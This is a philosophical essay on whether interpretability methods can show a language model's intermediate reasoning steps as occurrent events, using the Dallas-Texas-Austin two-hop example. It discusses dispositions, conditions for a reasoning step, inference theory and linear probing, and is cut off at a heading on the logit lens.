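# Whether interpretability can observe a language model's intermediate reasoning as occurrent events

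## What are occurrent thoughts and dispositions, and where would each be found in a language model?

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude build their answers by picking one likely word after another. Interpretability research tries to explain what these models do in terms people can understand. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates a behavioural branch, which studies only inputs and outputs, from a mechanistic branch, which studies the machinery in between. Among other things, researchers hope to find intermediate reasoning steps there that never appear in the model's text.

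A capable model continues the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The word "Texas" is not in the prompt, though a person answering the question would normally think of Texas first. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call the unnamed middle item, Texas, the bridge entity.

We can describe what the model did in two ways. The first is that the model thought of Texas during that run and got from there to Austin. The second is that the model is disposed to answer "Austin" when it receives this prompt, which is true even while the model sits unused on a disk and would be true whatever went on inside it. If the model did go by way of Texas, both descriptions are true, and the disagreement is over whether there is ever good reason to assert more than the second. "Thought" is used here in a functional sense, to mean an internal state with a certain content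 and a certain role. The distinction between the two descriptions does not depend on whether the model is conscious of anything.

### Occurrent and dispositional states

Philosophers of mind first drew the distinction between dispositional and occurrent states for people. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France still believes it while asleep. Chalmers gives this as an example of a dispositional attitude, which is typically inactive but can be activated. When the same person judges that France has won more medals than Australia, that judgement is an occurrent state, meaning that it is active at the time.

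The distinction is a special case of a wider one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates with a runner. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is in bed, but "Corina is running a six-minute mile" cannot. The first statement would still be false if there were no conditions under which she would run a mile in that time. A dispositional claim describes what something is prone to do, whether or not it is doing it now.

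Many philosophers picture dispositional beliefs as stored in memory and occurrent beliefs as retrieved from it. The same entry gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. Most of the time, this opinion is stored in his memory. When he retrieves it for reasoning or planning, he believes it occurrently. When he moves on to another topic, the occurrent belief ends but the dispositional one remains.

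An occurrent state can be unconscious, since a state may be at work in someone's reasoning without their noticing it. Philosophers sometimes also use "dispositional" for beliefs that a person holds without storing each one separately. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes, in some sense, that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. "Implicit" is a safer word for such beliefs because it avoids confusion with the first use of "dispositional". There is no end to these beliefs, which is one reason why Chalmers's proposed "thought logging", a running record of an AI system's attitudes, might have to be limited to occurrent ones.

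A person's occurrent judgements can also diverge from their dispositional beliefs. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, sees this in someone who sincerely affirms the intellectual equality of the races but frequently acts and reacts in ways that seem inconsistent with it. Similarly, in the Dallas case, a model could answer "Austin" every time without ever activating a representation of Texas. Even if it did activate one on some occasion, it could still be unreliable about Texas in general.

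### States, events and processes

"The model thought of Texas" reports an event, and observing an event takes more than observing a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) sets out a classic typology using the example of a mountaineer, Anita. Her knowing the shortest way up is a state. It may last for years, but it makes no sense to ask how long it took or whether she finished. Her walking uphill is an activity, because it has no natural end and any stretch of it is also walking uphill. Her climbing the mountain is an accomplishment, because it has an end point and half of it is not a climbing of the mountain. Her reaching the top is an achievement, which is instantaneous. Mourelatos, in *Events, processes, and states* (1978), argues that this typology is too closely tied to human agency and that a more basic division into events, processes and states fits any subject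 matter, as a division must if we are to apply it to a machine.

A snapshot shows a state. A photograph of Anita halfway up a slope shows where she is, but it could look the same whether she was going up, coming down or standing still. Georg Henrik von Wright analysed a change, in its most abstract form, as an ordered pair of an initial state and an end state. An inference requires more than this, because the first state has to bring about the second. For example, a model might go from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas to Austin. A researcher who finds Texas at one point in a run has found a candidate for the middle state, but still has to find the transitions into and out of it.

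The typology also clarifies what is in dispute. Processing a prompt is like Anita's walking uphill, because every part of it is also processing. Working out an answer in two steps is like her climb, because identifying the state and recalling its capital are different jobs, and the whole is incomplete until both are done. Nobody doubts that a language model processes its prompt. The dispute is about whether that processing, like a climb, consists of different steps that must all be done to complete it.

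### Tokens, layers and the meaning of "when"

Most current language models are transformers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes the design for philosophers. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word counts as one token, the Dallas prompt has eight. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that at first encodes the token but nothing about its neighbours. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention lets the vector at one position take in information from its own and earlier positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) refines the result. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position, here the one for "is", to assign probabilities to the next token. This computation, from input to prediction, is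 called a forward pass. To write a longer text, the model adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs again.

Later sections depend on one further detail. A layer adds its results to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it. If h(ℓ, t) is the vector entering layer ℓ at token position t, and a and m are the contributions of the attention mechanism and the MLP, then

h(ℓ+1, t) = h(ℓ, t) + a(ℓ, t) + m(ℓ, t).

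Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so it is the natural place to look for an intermediate result. If one layer computes "Texas" and a deeper layer uses that to compute "Austin", the residual stream carries the result from one to the other.

The model's computation uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Developers set the weights during training by running the model on large amounts of existing text and adjusting them step by step so that the model predicts the next word better. After training, the weights stay the same, whether the prompt is a question about Dallas or a request for a soup recipe. The model computes activations, which include every h, a and m in the equation, afresh from the weights and the current input. The same prompt produces the same activations each time, apart from rounding differences,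 so a researcher can replay an episode as often as necessary, with or without changes, which nobody can do with a person's train of thought.

One activation comes before another in a transformer if it can influence the other. Computers process all the positions of a prompt in parallel, one layer after another, but a different schedule would give the same numbers, so clock time doesn't determine whether Texas came before Austin. Within a forward pass, the residual stream at one layer and position can affect only deeper layers at the same or later positions. Order therefore depends on both depth and position, and some pairs of activations have no order at all. For example, the vector at layer 20 above "Dallas" and the vector at layer 5 above "is" cannot affect each other, so it is meaningless to ask which came first.

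In the example prompt, the words "capital" and "state" come before "Dallas", so the vectors at their positions cannot contain anything the model derived from "Dallas". If the model gets from Dallas to Texas, it does so at the position of "Dallas" or "is". If it then gets from Texas to Austin within the same forward pass, it does so at a deeper layer. A longer sequence of steps is possible only when the model writes its intermediate words down, because each written word re-enters at the first layer as new input.

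### Activations as occurrent states, weights as dispositions

Chalmers suggests that a neural network's activations would encode occurrent attitudes and its weights would encode dispositional ones. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise describe activations as temporary states of a particular computation, and weights as the more permanent store of what the model has learned. In the 2026 version of their paper, they explicitly connect this contrast with the philosophers' distinction between occurrent and dispositional belief.

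Goldstein and Levinstein use this distinction to answer an argument based on the philosopher Grace Helton's account of belief. Helton holds that you have a belief only if you ought to revise it in the face of strong counter-evidence, and that you ought to do something only if you can. A model in use cannot revise its weights, which seems to rule out its having beliefs. But its activations do respond to evidence in the prompt, and Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that Helton's argument still allows a model to have occurrent beliefs. In place of dispositional beliefs, such a model would have fixed dispositional representations that guide what it does. Harry's opinion of plaid ties is nearly the reverse case, because it is stored most of the time and only occasionally occurrent.

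In the Dallas example, this mapping implies that whatever the model has learned about Dallas, Texas and Austin is already in its weights before the prompt arrives. If the model thinks of Texas, that thought will show up in the activations. The mapping is useful for deciding where to look for a thought of Texas, but it does not establish that there is one.

One difficulty is that a model has far more activations than reasoning steps. On Jaegwon Kim's account, as summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an event consists of an object, a property and a time, so the residual stream's having a certain value at layer 12 above the word "of" is already an event. Some philosophers hold that an event must involve a change, but each layer changes the residual stream at every position, so every activation would still be the product of an event. Few of these activations can be steps in working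 out where Dallas is. Some will reflect grammar or word order, and even a pattern that encodes Texas might be only an association that the name Dallas triggers, as it might trigger oil or football, and play no part in producing the answer.

Chalmers also points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* may both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition may be represented as a belief, a goal or a supposition. An active concept of Texas therefore does not amount to a judgement that Dallas is in Texas.

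The weights do not behave much like Harry's memory. In the storage picture, an item lies idle until something fetches it, whereas the weights take part in every forward pass, turning the activations at one layer into those at the next. The weights also need not hold "Dallas is in Texas" and "Austin is the capital of Texas" as two items for the model to combine. Training might have produced that arrangement, or it might have produced a direct link from Dallas to "Austin" that applies when the question is about a state capital. In both cases the basis of the answer is in the weights and the run is full of activations, so the mapping does not show which one training produced.

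The mapping also seems to put one class of states in the wrong place. Suppose a long prompt begins by mentioning that Priya left her key in the blue drawer, then covers other topics for several pages. The weights contain nothing about Priya's key. The information is in the activations at the early positions, where self-attention can retrieve it if a question about the key comes up later. Until then it is available but unused, like Harry's opinion of plaid ties between his encounters with them. So a model holds at least some of its dispositional states in activations.

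### What "disposition" can refer to

People apply the word "disposition" to the weights, to activations and to behaviour, and mean something different each time. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is a glass disposed to shatter when struck. Striking is the stimulus and shattering is the manifestation. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. David Lewis refined this by requiring the object to have an intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would jointly cause it to do M.

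In the Dallas case, C is the prompt, M is the answer "Austin", and the natural candidate for B is the weights. Philosophers call a property like B the causal basis of a disposition. *The Identity Theory* explains this as a categorical property, such as the molecular structure of the glass, that makes a causal contribution to the disposition's manifestations. Strictly speaking, the weights are the basis of the model's disposition to answer "Austin", though people often speak of the disposition itself as stored there. The disposition lasts as long as the weights stay the same.

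Lewis's formula requires that B and C together cause the answer, but it does not specify how. One of his own examples shows why the process matters. When a styrofoam dish is struck, a man who hates styrofoam recognizes the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but Lewis replies that it is not fragile, because fragility means breaking through a direct and standard process. Similarly, a model whose prompt begins with an instruction to answer "Austin" to everything will get the Dallas question right whatever it has learned about Texas. Conversely, a model instructed never to name a city may not answer "Austin" even though its weights are unchanged, just as a fragile glass may not break when struck if it is in thick packing material. So even a claim about what a model has stored can depend on how it produces its answers.

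An activation can be an occurrent state and also have dispositions. We could reword the prompt to begin "Dallas is in a state whose" and end with "capital is", "largest city is" or "governor is". Because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the activations at "Dallas" are the same in all three versions. If they encode Texas, they are ready to contribute to "Austin" under the first ending, "Houston" under the second and a politician's name under the third. They have this disposition only during the run. Similarly, a set mousetrap is in a definite condition now, and we usually describe that condition by what would happen if a mouse came.

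The word can also refer to a pattern of behaviour across prompts. The model answers "Austin" when someone rephrases the question, asks it in French or replaces Dallas with Houston, and it answers "Sacramento" when the city is Oakland. Anyone can establish such a pattern from the model's answers alone. Nothing inside the model has to represent the pattern itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of a chess program that nearly always tries to get its queen out early. This behaviour results from many specific strategies its programmers gave it, but no part of the program represents that aim. Similarly, two models with different weights might agree on every prompt that anyone tries, even if only one of them represents Texas as an intermediate step.

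Most of this is compatible with the claim that the model thought of Texas. If it did, the thought had a basis in the weights, and the activation that carried it could have had other effects in other circumstances. The claim conflicts only with the view that talk of reasoning steps describes just a pattern across prompts. That view has a precedent in strict dispositional theories of belief, which hold that a passing thought can manifest a belief but cannot be one. To answer that view for the Dallas prompt, a researcher would have to find a representation of Texas in the activations from that run and show that the model used it to reach "Austin".

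## What must be shown before an internal state counts as a reasoning step?

Suppose a model is answering the Dallas question and a researcher finds something in its activations that seems to stand for Texas. That state must meet five conditions to be a step in the model's reasoning.

1. Presence: the state is active in the run that produced the answer.
2. Content: it represents Texas, however someone words the prompt.
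3. Use: the answer depends on it.
4. Order: it is in place before the model has settled on "Austin".
5. Transition: the move from it to "Austin" depends on its representing Texas.

### Presence, content, use and order

The claim that the model thought of Texas is about one run, and evidence about other runs cannot settle it. A model that nearly always represents the state before it names the capital could still have learned a direct answer to a question that appears often in the training text, and an average over many prompts would hide that exception. Showing that the model has learned where Dallas is would not be enough either, because the weights hold that knowledge in every run, even when the prompt has nothing to do with Dallas.

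The content condition is harder to meet. When researchers report a "Texas feature", they may mean a pattern of numbers in the model or what that pattern represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the philosophers' terms, "vehicle" for the pattern and "content" for what it represents. Vehicles are easy to find, since every activation is a pattern of numbers, but it is difficult to justify a claim about their content.

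Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe tests of sensitivity and specificity, using a pattern that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern was sensitive to the Golden Gate Bridge because it became active for various descriptions of the bridge, in several languages, and for pictures of it. It was also specific because it was most active only when the bridge was present. Without the second result, the pattern might have stood for bridges in general or for famous landmarks. By the same tests, a Texas pattern should become active for "Dallas", "Houston" and "the Lone Star State", and should stay weak for Oklahoma, oil and football.

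A pattern could pass both tests and still only correlate with Texas, without representing it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that a representation must also be able to be wrong. Their example is a frog with a neural state that flies usually cause and bees sometimes cause. If the state represented whatever caused it, its content would be "fly or bee" and it could never be wrong. Many theories therefore tie content to function. On these theories, the state represents flies if evolution or learning selected it for its role in dealing with flies. Training might give functions to a model's internal states in the same way.

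Millière and Buckner also describe a way to investigate a particular error, using the example of a model that gives a singular subject a plural verb. In the Dallas case, the corresponding error would be to answer "Oklahoma City". If a researcher finds that the internal state stood for Oklahoma, and that changing only this internal state to stand for Texas makes the model answer "Austin", that is some evidence that the model had misidentified which U.S. state Dallas is in.

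The use condition excludes information that the model contains but does not use. The obvious test is to remove the internal state representing Texas and see whether the answer changes, but either result can mislead. Crude damage to the activations would change almost any answer, so a changed answer is evidence of use only if the researcher removed little else. An unchanged answer does not prove that the state was unused, because the model may also have a direct route to "Austin" that is enough to produce the answer by itself.

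The order condition excludes afterthoughts. A person who simply remembers that the answer is Austin may then think "which is in Texas, of course". Similarly, a transformer might arrive at "Austin" many layers before its final prediction. A Texas state that arose between those two points, because Austin is in Texas, could strengthen the answer without having led to it. Removing this state would make "Austin" less probable, so the state would pass a test of use. Any state that affects the output comes before it, so a researcher also needs to check whether the Texas state came before the earliest sign of "Austin" inside the model.

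### Block's lookup-table machine

No number of correct answers is enough to show that a system meets these conditions. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, made this point with an imaginary machine. Programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is finite. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it continues in this way until the hour is up.

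Block describes a machine that would reply sensibly to anything a judge typed, but he thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies. He thought two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation while only one of them was intelligent, because they process information differently.

If the judge asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the machine prints "Austin". A programmer may have thought of Texas before the conversation began. The machine's place in the list is an internal state that leads to the answer. However, the machine would be at a different place if the judge had asked about Houston or put the question in French, and these places have nothing in common that stands for Texas. No state of the machine meets the content condition, so no thought of Texas occurs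 during the run.

Block's machine only replays what its programmers worked out, so if it makes a good pun, the credit goes to whichever programmer thought of it. He denies that every machine's intelligence would therefore belong to its programmers, because a machine with general methods of learning and problem-solving would have intelligence of its own. Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by performance. He answers with the case of Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only relaying each one's moves to the other. We withdraw our praise when we learn this, which suggests that the ordinary concept already takes account of how a performance is produced. Block is less sure what he would say if human beings turned out to work like his machine, though he thinks the evidence is against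 it.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10^43 sequences of ten words, and an hour's conversation is far longer than that. His argument needs only the possibility in principle, but the machine's size matters when people compare language models to it. Millière and Buckner reject the comparison as a literal description, because models produce text that is absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. This does not settle the Dallas case, because a table that pairs a few thousand American cities with state capitals would be tiny, and a model that reasons on other tasks could still use something like it for this one.

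### A memorised answer and an idle thought

A person can have such a table too. A quiz contestant might have memorised "Austin" as the reply to this question and also know that Dallas is in Texas. She then has a dispositional belief that would have supported her answer, but if she replies from memory without thinking of Texas, that belief plays no part. A follow-up question about Oakland might reveal that she answered from memory, unless she has memorised that reply too.

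Now suppose that the name Dallas makes her picture a map of Texas while the memorised answer comes to her. The thought has the right content and may come before the answer, but it isn't a reasoning step, because she would have said "Austin" without it. A model could also contain a state that represents Texas but doesn't affect its answer, and a researcher who only read the model's activations couldn't tell whether the state affected the answer.

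A further variation shows why the transition condition is necessary. The contestant is nervous, and the picture of Texas, where she grew up, calms her enough to remember the memorised answer. This time the thought is present, has the right content, comes first and affects what she says. Its content even matters, since a map of California would not have calmed her. But the thought is not a reasoning step, because in a reasoning step a change in what the internal state represents leads to a corresponding change in the conclusion. Someone who was working out the answer and mistook Texas for California would have said "Sacramento", whereas a map of California would have left this contestant unable to answer.

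A transition in a neural network can depend on content in this sense too. Strictly speaking, only the numbers in the network have effects, so content cannot be an extra cause. Williams and colleagues make the general point that vehicles are the causes, and content makes sense of what they cause. The vehicle that represents Texas leads to "Austin", and the one that represents California leads to "Sacramento". This pattern is intelligible only in terms of what the vehicles represent.

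Researchers argue in a circle if they call a state "Texas" because it produces "Austin", and then say it produces "Austin" because it represents Texas. They can avoid this by first identifying the state from the prompts that activate it, then testing how it affects the answer.

### Carroll's regress

It may seem that a reasoner also needs to represent the principle that leads from premises to conclusion. Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, showed why this cannot be a general requirement. In his dialogue, the Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid:

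(A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.

(B) In a certain triangle, two of the sides are each equal to some third length.

The conclusion is (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise does not yet accept Z, and he challenges Achilles to force him to. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and Achilles writes it down, but the Tortoise then asks why he must accept Z given A, B and C. Achilles has to add (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then (E) in the same way. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has recorded a thousand and one steps and there are several million to come.

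One could object that the Tortoise's puzzle is about psychology and not logic, because Euclid's conclusion Z follows from A and B whether or not the Tortoise accepts it. The psychology is what matters here, because a reasoner who could draw a conclusion only after adding the rule as another premise would never reach one. People can state a rule and use it as a premise, as they do in a written proof, but they then rely on another rule that they have not stated. Pavese concludes from the regress that reasoning without presuppositions is impossible.

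In the Dallas case, the premises are that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. A model that reasoned from them would not need another activation to represent the rule "if both are true, Austin is the answer", because its weights could turn the states that represent the premises into one that represents the answer. So failing to find a representation of the rule is not evidence against reasoning.

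### Taking a premise to support a conclusion

Some philosophers think that inference requires more than a transition that follows a rule. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes waking up and recalling that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. The thought is quick and easy, but it is still something he does. If a knock on the head caused one belief to follow another, that would not be an inference.

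According to Boghossian, the difference is that inferring "necessarily involves the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion" and drawing the conclusion because of this. Philosophers call this the Taking Condition. It explains why inference seems to be an action, and why it is odd for a person to infer from her horoscope that she will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no guide to test results.

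McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, argue that the condition demands too much. If taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing that they do, anyone who reasons needs the concept of support, or of a reason, which young children and animals may lack. Boghossian discusses a child playing hide and seek who sees Jill's bicycle against a tree and concludes that Jill must be hiding behind a different tree. The child might be unable to form any thought about whether the evidence supports the conclusion. It is also unclear what the belief does in reasoning. If it serves as another premise, Carroll's regress begins again. If it helps the thinker apply a rule, the thinker seems to need a further inference to see that the rule fits the case. Boghossian suggests that taking might be a basic kind of state, different from belief, but this does not explain how taking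 leads anyone to a conclusion.

Several others reject the condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that it would prevent us from explaining a person's inferences by processes below the level of the person, but he thinks we should drop it. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition could not account for all the knowledge we ordinarily gain by inference. Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, would replace it with a requirement to explain cases like the horoscope, which he compares to Moore's paradox, the oddness of saying "it is raining but I don't believe it". McHugh and Way think a weaker condition could explain these cases, namely that a person who infers must not take the premises to fail to support the conclusion.

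McHugh and Way also distinguish taking a premise to support a conclusion from merely treating it as support, which doesn't require representing the support relation. Treating is closer to what interpretability research could find. A model treats Texas as relevant to the capital if its later computation uses Texas in the right way. Taking may well be necessary for deliberate human reasoning, but requiring it for a step inside a single forward pass would exclude models almost by definition, along with much of human thought.

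### Inference and association

A transition that depends on content might still be an association. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. Their claim is conditional, because they assume without argument that a model has mental states that represent the world, and ask only how it gets from one state to another.

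In an association, one state activates another through a stored link rather than through a rule, as when thinking of Paris brings France to mind. The link is not a judgment, so a person can associate lawyers with dishonesty without judging that lawyers are dishonest. If a language model's states are linked this way, "Dallas" might activate Texas and then "Austin" without the model inferring anything.

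Gottlieb and colleagues take a stricter notion of inference from the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who argue that inference requires a rule in the system's architecture that applies to thoughts because of their structure. For example, the rule "If F then G; F; therefore G" applies whether the thoughts are about rain and streets or chairs and colours. Such a rule is different from a behavioural disposition, because a system could regularly behave as the rule prescribes without containing it, or contain it but often fail to follow it because of other influences.

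Gottlieb and colleagues look at what can change a transition, rather than looking for such a rule inside the model. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a dish of preserved fish, will feel sick at its smell in future, even after learning that the fish had poison on it. Extinction (repeatedly meeting one item without the other) or counterconditioning (attaching an opposite value to an item) can weaken the association. An inference, by contrast, should respond to reasons. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition, they argue, it is probably associative, and they claim that all of a model's transitions are like this.

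They consider four ways to change a model's behaviour. The first is more training on text. A toy model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously", but after training on Wikipedia it will be more likely to follow it with "peacefully". They call this extinction. The second is training on human ratings, where low scores can stop a model from replying "that's a stupid question". They call this counterconditioning. The third is changing the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model picks words and does not target any particular transition.

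The fourth, chatting, is the difficult case. A user can tell a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, which looks like giving it a reason. Given a prompt that pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can also correctly pair 4 with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like associative learning. But they argue that a thinker can act on a reason only if the thinker believes it. They place a model's beliefs, if it has any, in the weights, which do not change during a chat, so they conclude that nothing a user types can become the model's reason. They also consider whether a user could rationally redirect the model's attention. On the account they use, attention is open to rational assessment only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, so appealing to redirected attention would assume what it was meant to show.

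This argument is weakest in its account of where a model's beliefs are located. Gottlieb and colleagues cite Chalmers for placing standing beliefs in the weights, but they omit Goldstein and Levinstein's view that a model may also have occurrent beliefs in its activations. If someone tells you that Baltimore is not in Texas, you can reason from it at once, before it has become a lasting memory. Similarly, if a model can hold a reason in its activations for the length of a conversation, its fixed weights don't prevent it from reasoning from it.

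How a model learned a transition also does not show what kind of transition it is. Millière and Buckner report that Wu and colleagues trained a transformer to follow chains of variables in simple programs, where one variable refers to another and eventually to a value. Ordinary training first produced shallow shortcuts tied to particular content, then a general procedure that worked whatever the variables were. This conflicts with earlier evidence, cited by Gottlieb and colleagues, that transformers do not bind variables in this way. The newer result shows that a transformer can learn such a procedure, but Wu and colleagues trained theirs for the task. It remains open whether the procedure meets Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard and how often models trained on ordinary text learn one like it.

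The line between association and inference may not be sharp. Buckner argues elsewhere that inference is a refined kind of association. He gives the example of some lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in sandy riverbeds, though lions usually leave giraffes alone. On his view, a lioness who recognises that a giraffe is stuck in this way is making an inference, because she judges the situation by its similarity to past cases. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that the distinction may be imprecise, but if Buckner is right, showing that a model associates would not show that it fails to infer.

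Their conclusion has limited bearing on whether a model thought of Texas, because an association between two active states is also an event. If "Dallas" activated a representation of Texas, and that representation then activated "Austin" because of its content, the model took an intermediate step whether or not it followed a logical rule. The transition condition therefore allows associations. To call the step an inference in the stricter sense, a researcher would need evidence of a procedure that also works for unfamiliar content. For example, a prompt could invent a country, its capital and another city in it, then ask for the capital of the country that contains that city. A stored link between the names could not supply the answer, because the names would be new to the model.

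### What each method can test

Researchers have four main kinds of evidence. They can decode a concept from the activations, intervene on a state and record what happens to the output, or compare the timing of different states by the layers and positions at which they appear. The fourth kind is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, which is easy to read but may not match the computation that produced the answer.

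| Method | Presence | Content | Use | Order | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Yes | Partly: finds information, which may have no function | No | Only when combined with timing | No |
| Intervention | Partly: may create a state that was not there | Partly: through effects on the answer | Yes, if the change is selective | Partly: by changing one layer at a time | Yes, if the answer changes to match |
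| Timing | Only when combined with decoding | No | No | Yes | No |
| Written reasoning | For the words only | For the words only | Only if someone edits the text | For the words only | Only if someone edits the text |

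## What do probes and other decoding methods observe?

A decoding method translates the vector at one layer and token position into something a person can read, such as a yes or no, a list of words or a sentence. Each method needs a rule for the translation, and most doubts about decoding concern how much of the output comes from the rule rather than the vector.

### Linear probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents Texas when it processes the Dallas prompt. She collects a thousand prompts that mention an American city, half of them about cities in Texas. She runs the model on each and saves the residual stream at, say, layer 15 above the last token. She then looks for a vector of weights w and a number b such that

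score = w · h + b

is positive for the Texas prompts and negative for the others. This is a linear probe. If it also sorts new prompts correctly, she applies it to the Dallas run, and a positive score is her evidence that the vector in that run encoded Texas. With a matrix in place of w, a probe can choose among many labels. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, probes recover the subject, verb and object of a sentence from the vector above its full stop.

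The probe is deliberately restricted to a weighted sum, because a more complex probe could supply the knowledge itself. Any vector that identifies Dallas already contains the information that the city is in Texas, so a probe trained on enough geography could read "Texas" off the token "Dallas" before the first layer had run. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, makes the point with his own poor German. He cannot recognise German verbs, but a mind-reader who knew German could use that knowledge to combine his reactions to various letter combinations into a pattern that occurs whenever he sees a verb. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates whether information is present from how complex a decoder must be to extract it. A successful linear probe shows that a very simple decoder is enough, so later layers could extract the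 information easily too.

Even a linear probe can learn the task by itself. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so the probe's weights could memorise the Texas cities without relying on anything they have in common. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem in grammar, where a probe for grammatical category may be detecting which word is present. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang introduced a check called a control task, which gives each word type a random label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. Here, the researcher would assign each city a colour by coin toss and fit a second probe to predict the colours. The model cannot have learned these colours, so any success on cities the second probe was trained on is memorisation. If the Texas probe does much better than the colour probe, it is selective, and its success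 is harder to attribute to memorisation.

A selective probe may still be detecting a correlate of the property it was trained to predict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe for one may be detecting the other. Selectivity also does not show that any later layer uses the information.

### A made-up case in which Texas is idle

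Imagine a model whose residual stream contains only two numbers at some layer, h = (t, a). The model sets t to 1 if the prompt involves Texas and to −1 if it does not. Separately, it has memorised the answers to four prompts, and it sets a to 1 for "Austin" and −1 for "Houston". The remaining layers compute

score(Austin) − score(Houston) = 0 · t + 5 · a,

so they ignore t.

| Prompt | Vector | Vector without t | Answer, before and after |
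|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | Austin |
| The largest city in the state containing Dallas is | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | Houston |
| The first name of the film spy Powers is | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | Austin |
| The surname of the singer Whitney is | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | Houston |

A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 identifies the Texas prompts perfectly. Setting t to zero changes no answer, but it removes all information about Texas. The Dallas capital prompt then has the same vector as the film prompt, and the largest-city prompt has the same vector as the singer prompt, so no new probe, linear or not, could identify the Texas prompts better than chance.

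The example depends on the choice of prompts. Suppose the researcher had used only capital questions about Dallas and Oakland, with a = 1 for "Austin" and a = −1 for "Sacramento". The vectors would be (1, 1) and (−1, −1). After she deleted t, a new probe could still identify Texas from a, because "Austin" and Texas always occur together in those prompts. Her original probe might also have used the answer, a, rather than t.

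Deleting a component also affects only later computation. If an earlier layer had worked out "Austin" from Texas and left the Texas component in place, the vectors would look the same. We know this model memorised its answers only because we invented the model that way.

### Decodable information in real models

In 2021 Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe uses and measures how much worse the model performs. They found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the model's performance depends on that information.

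To test whether a model needs a piece of information, many researchers take a shortcut and delete only the single direction that their probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether this removes the information, using small sequence models that tracked properties such as the depth of nested brackets. After deleting the direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to what was left. For a transformer on the bracket task, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion, although the model's own task accuracy fell by close to a third. Across all the tasks and architectures, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. The information was still there in another form, so the size of the drop in task accuracy doesn't show whether the model needed it.

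Jiang then deleted one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance. Two small pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 0.03. Some representations that had seemed unused in the single-direction test supported most of the models' performance on the task. Decodable information is therefore sometimes heavily used, and deleting only one direction can fail to reveal this. The method removes only what a linear probe can decode, and the models were far smaller than those behind current chatbots.

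Other experiments found that probes can read information well beyond the places where it affects the model's output. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the 32-layer model Chameleon-7B distinguished navigation problems from logic problems with an accuracy of 1.000 at every layer, although the causal influence was concentrated around layer 5. The perfect score is not very surprising, because the two kinds of problem use different words, and since it was the same at every layer, it could not be used to locate the causal influence. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) reports that a probe could read geometric relations from a frozen model that the model often failed to express in its answers. Correcting for the model's preference for certain label words narrowed the gap between what the probe could read and what the model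 answered, but did not close it.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

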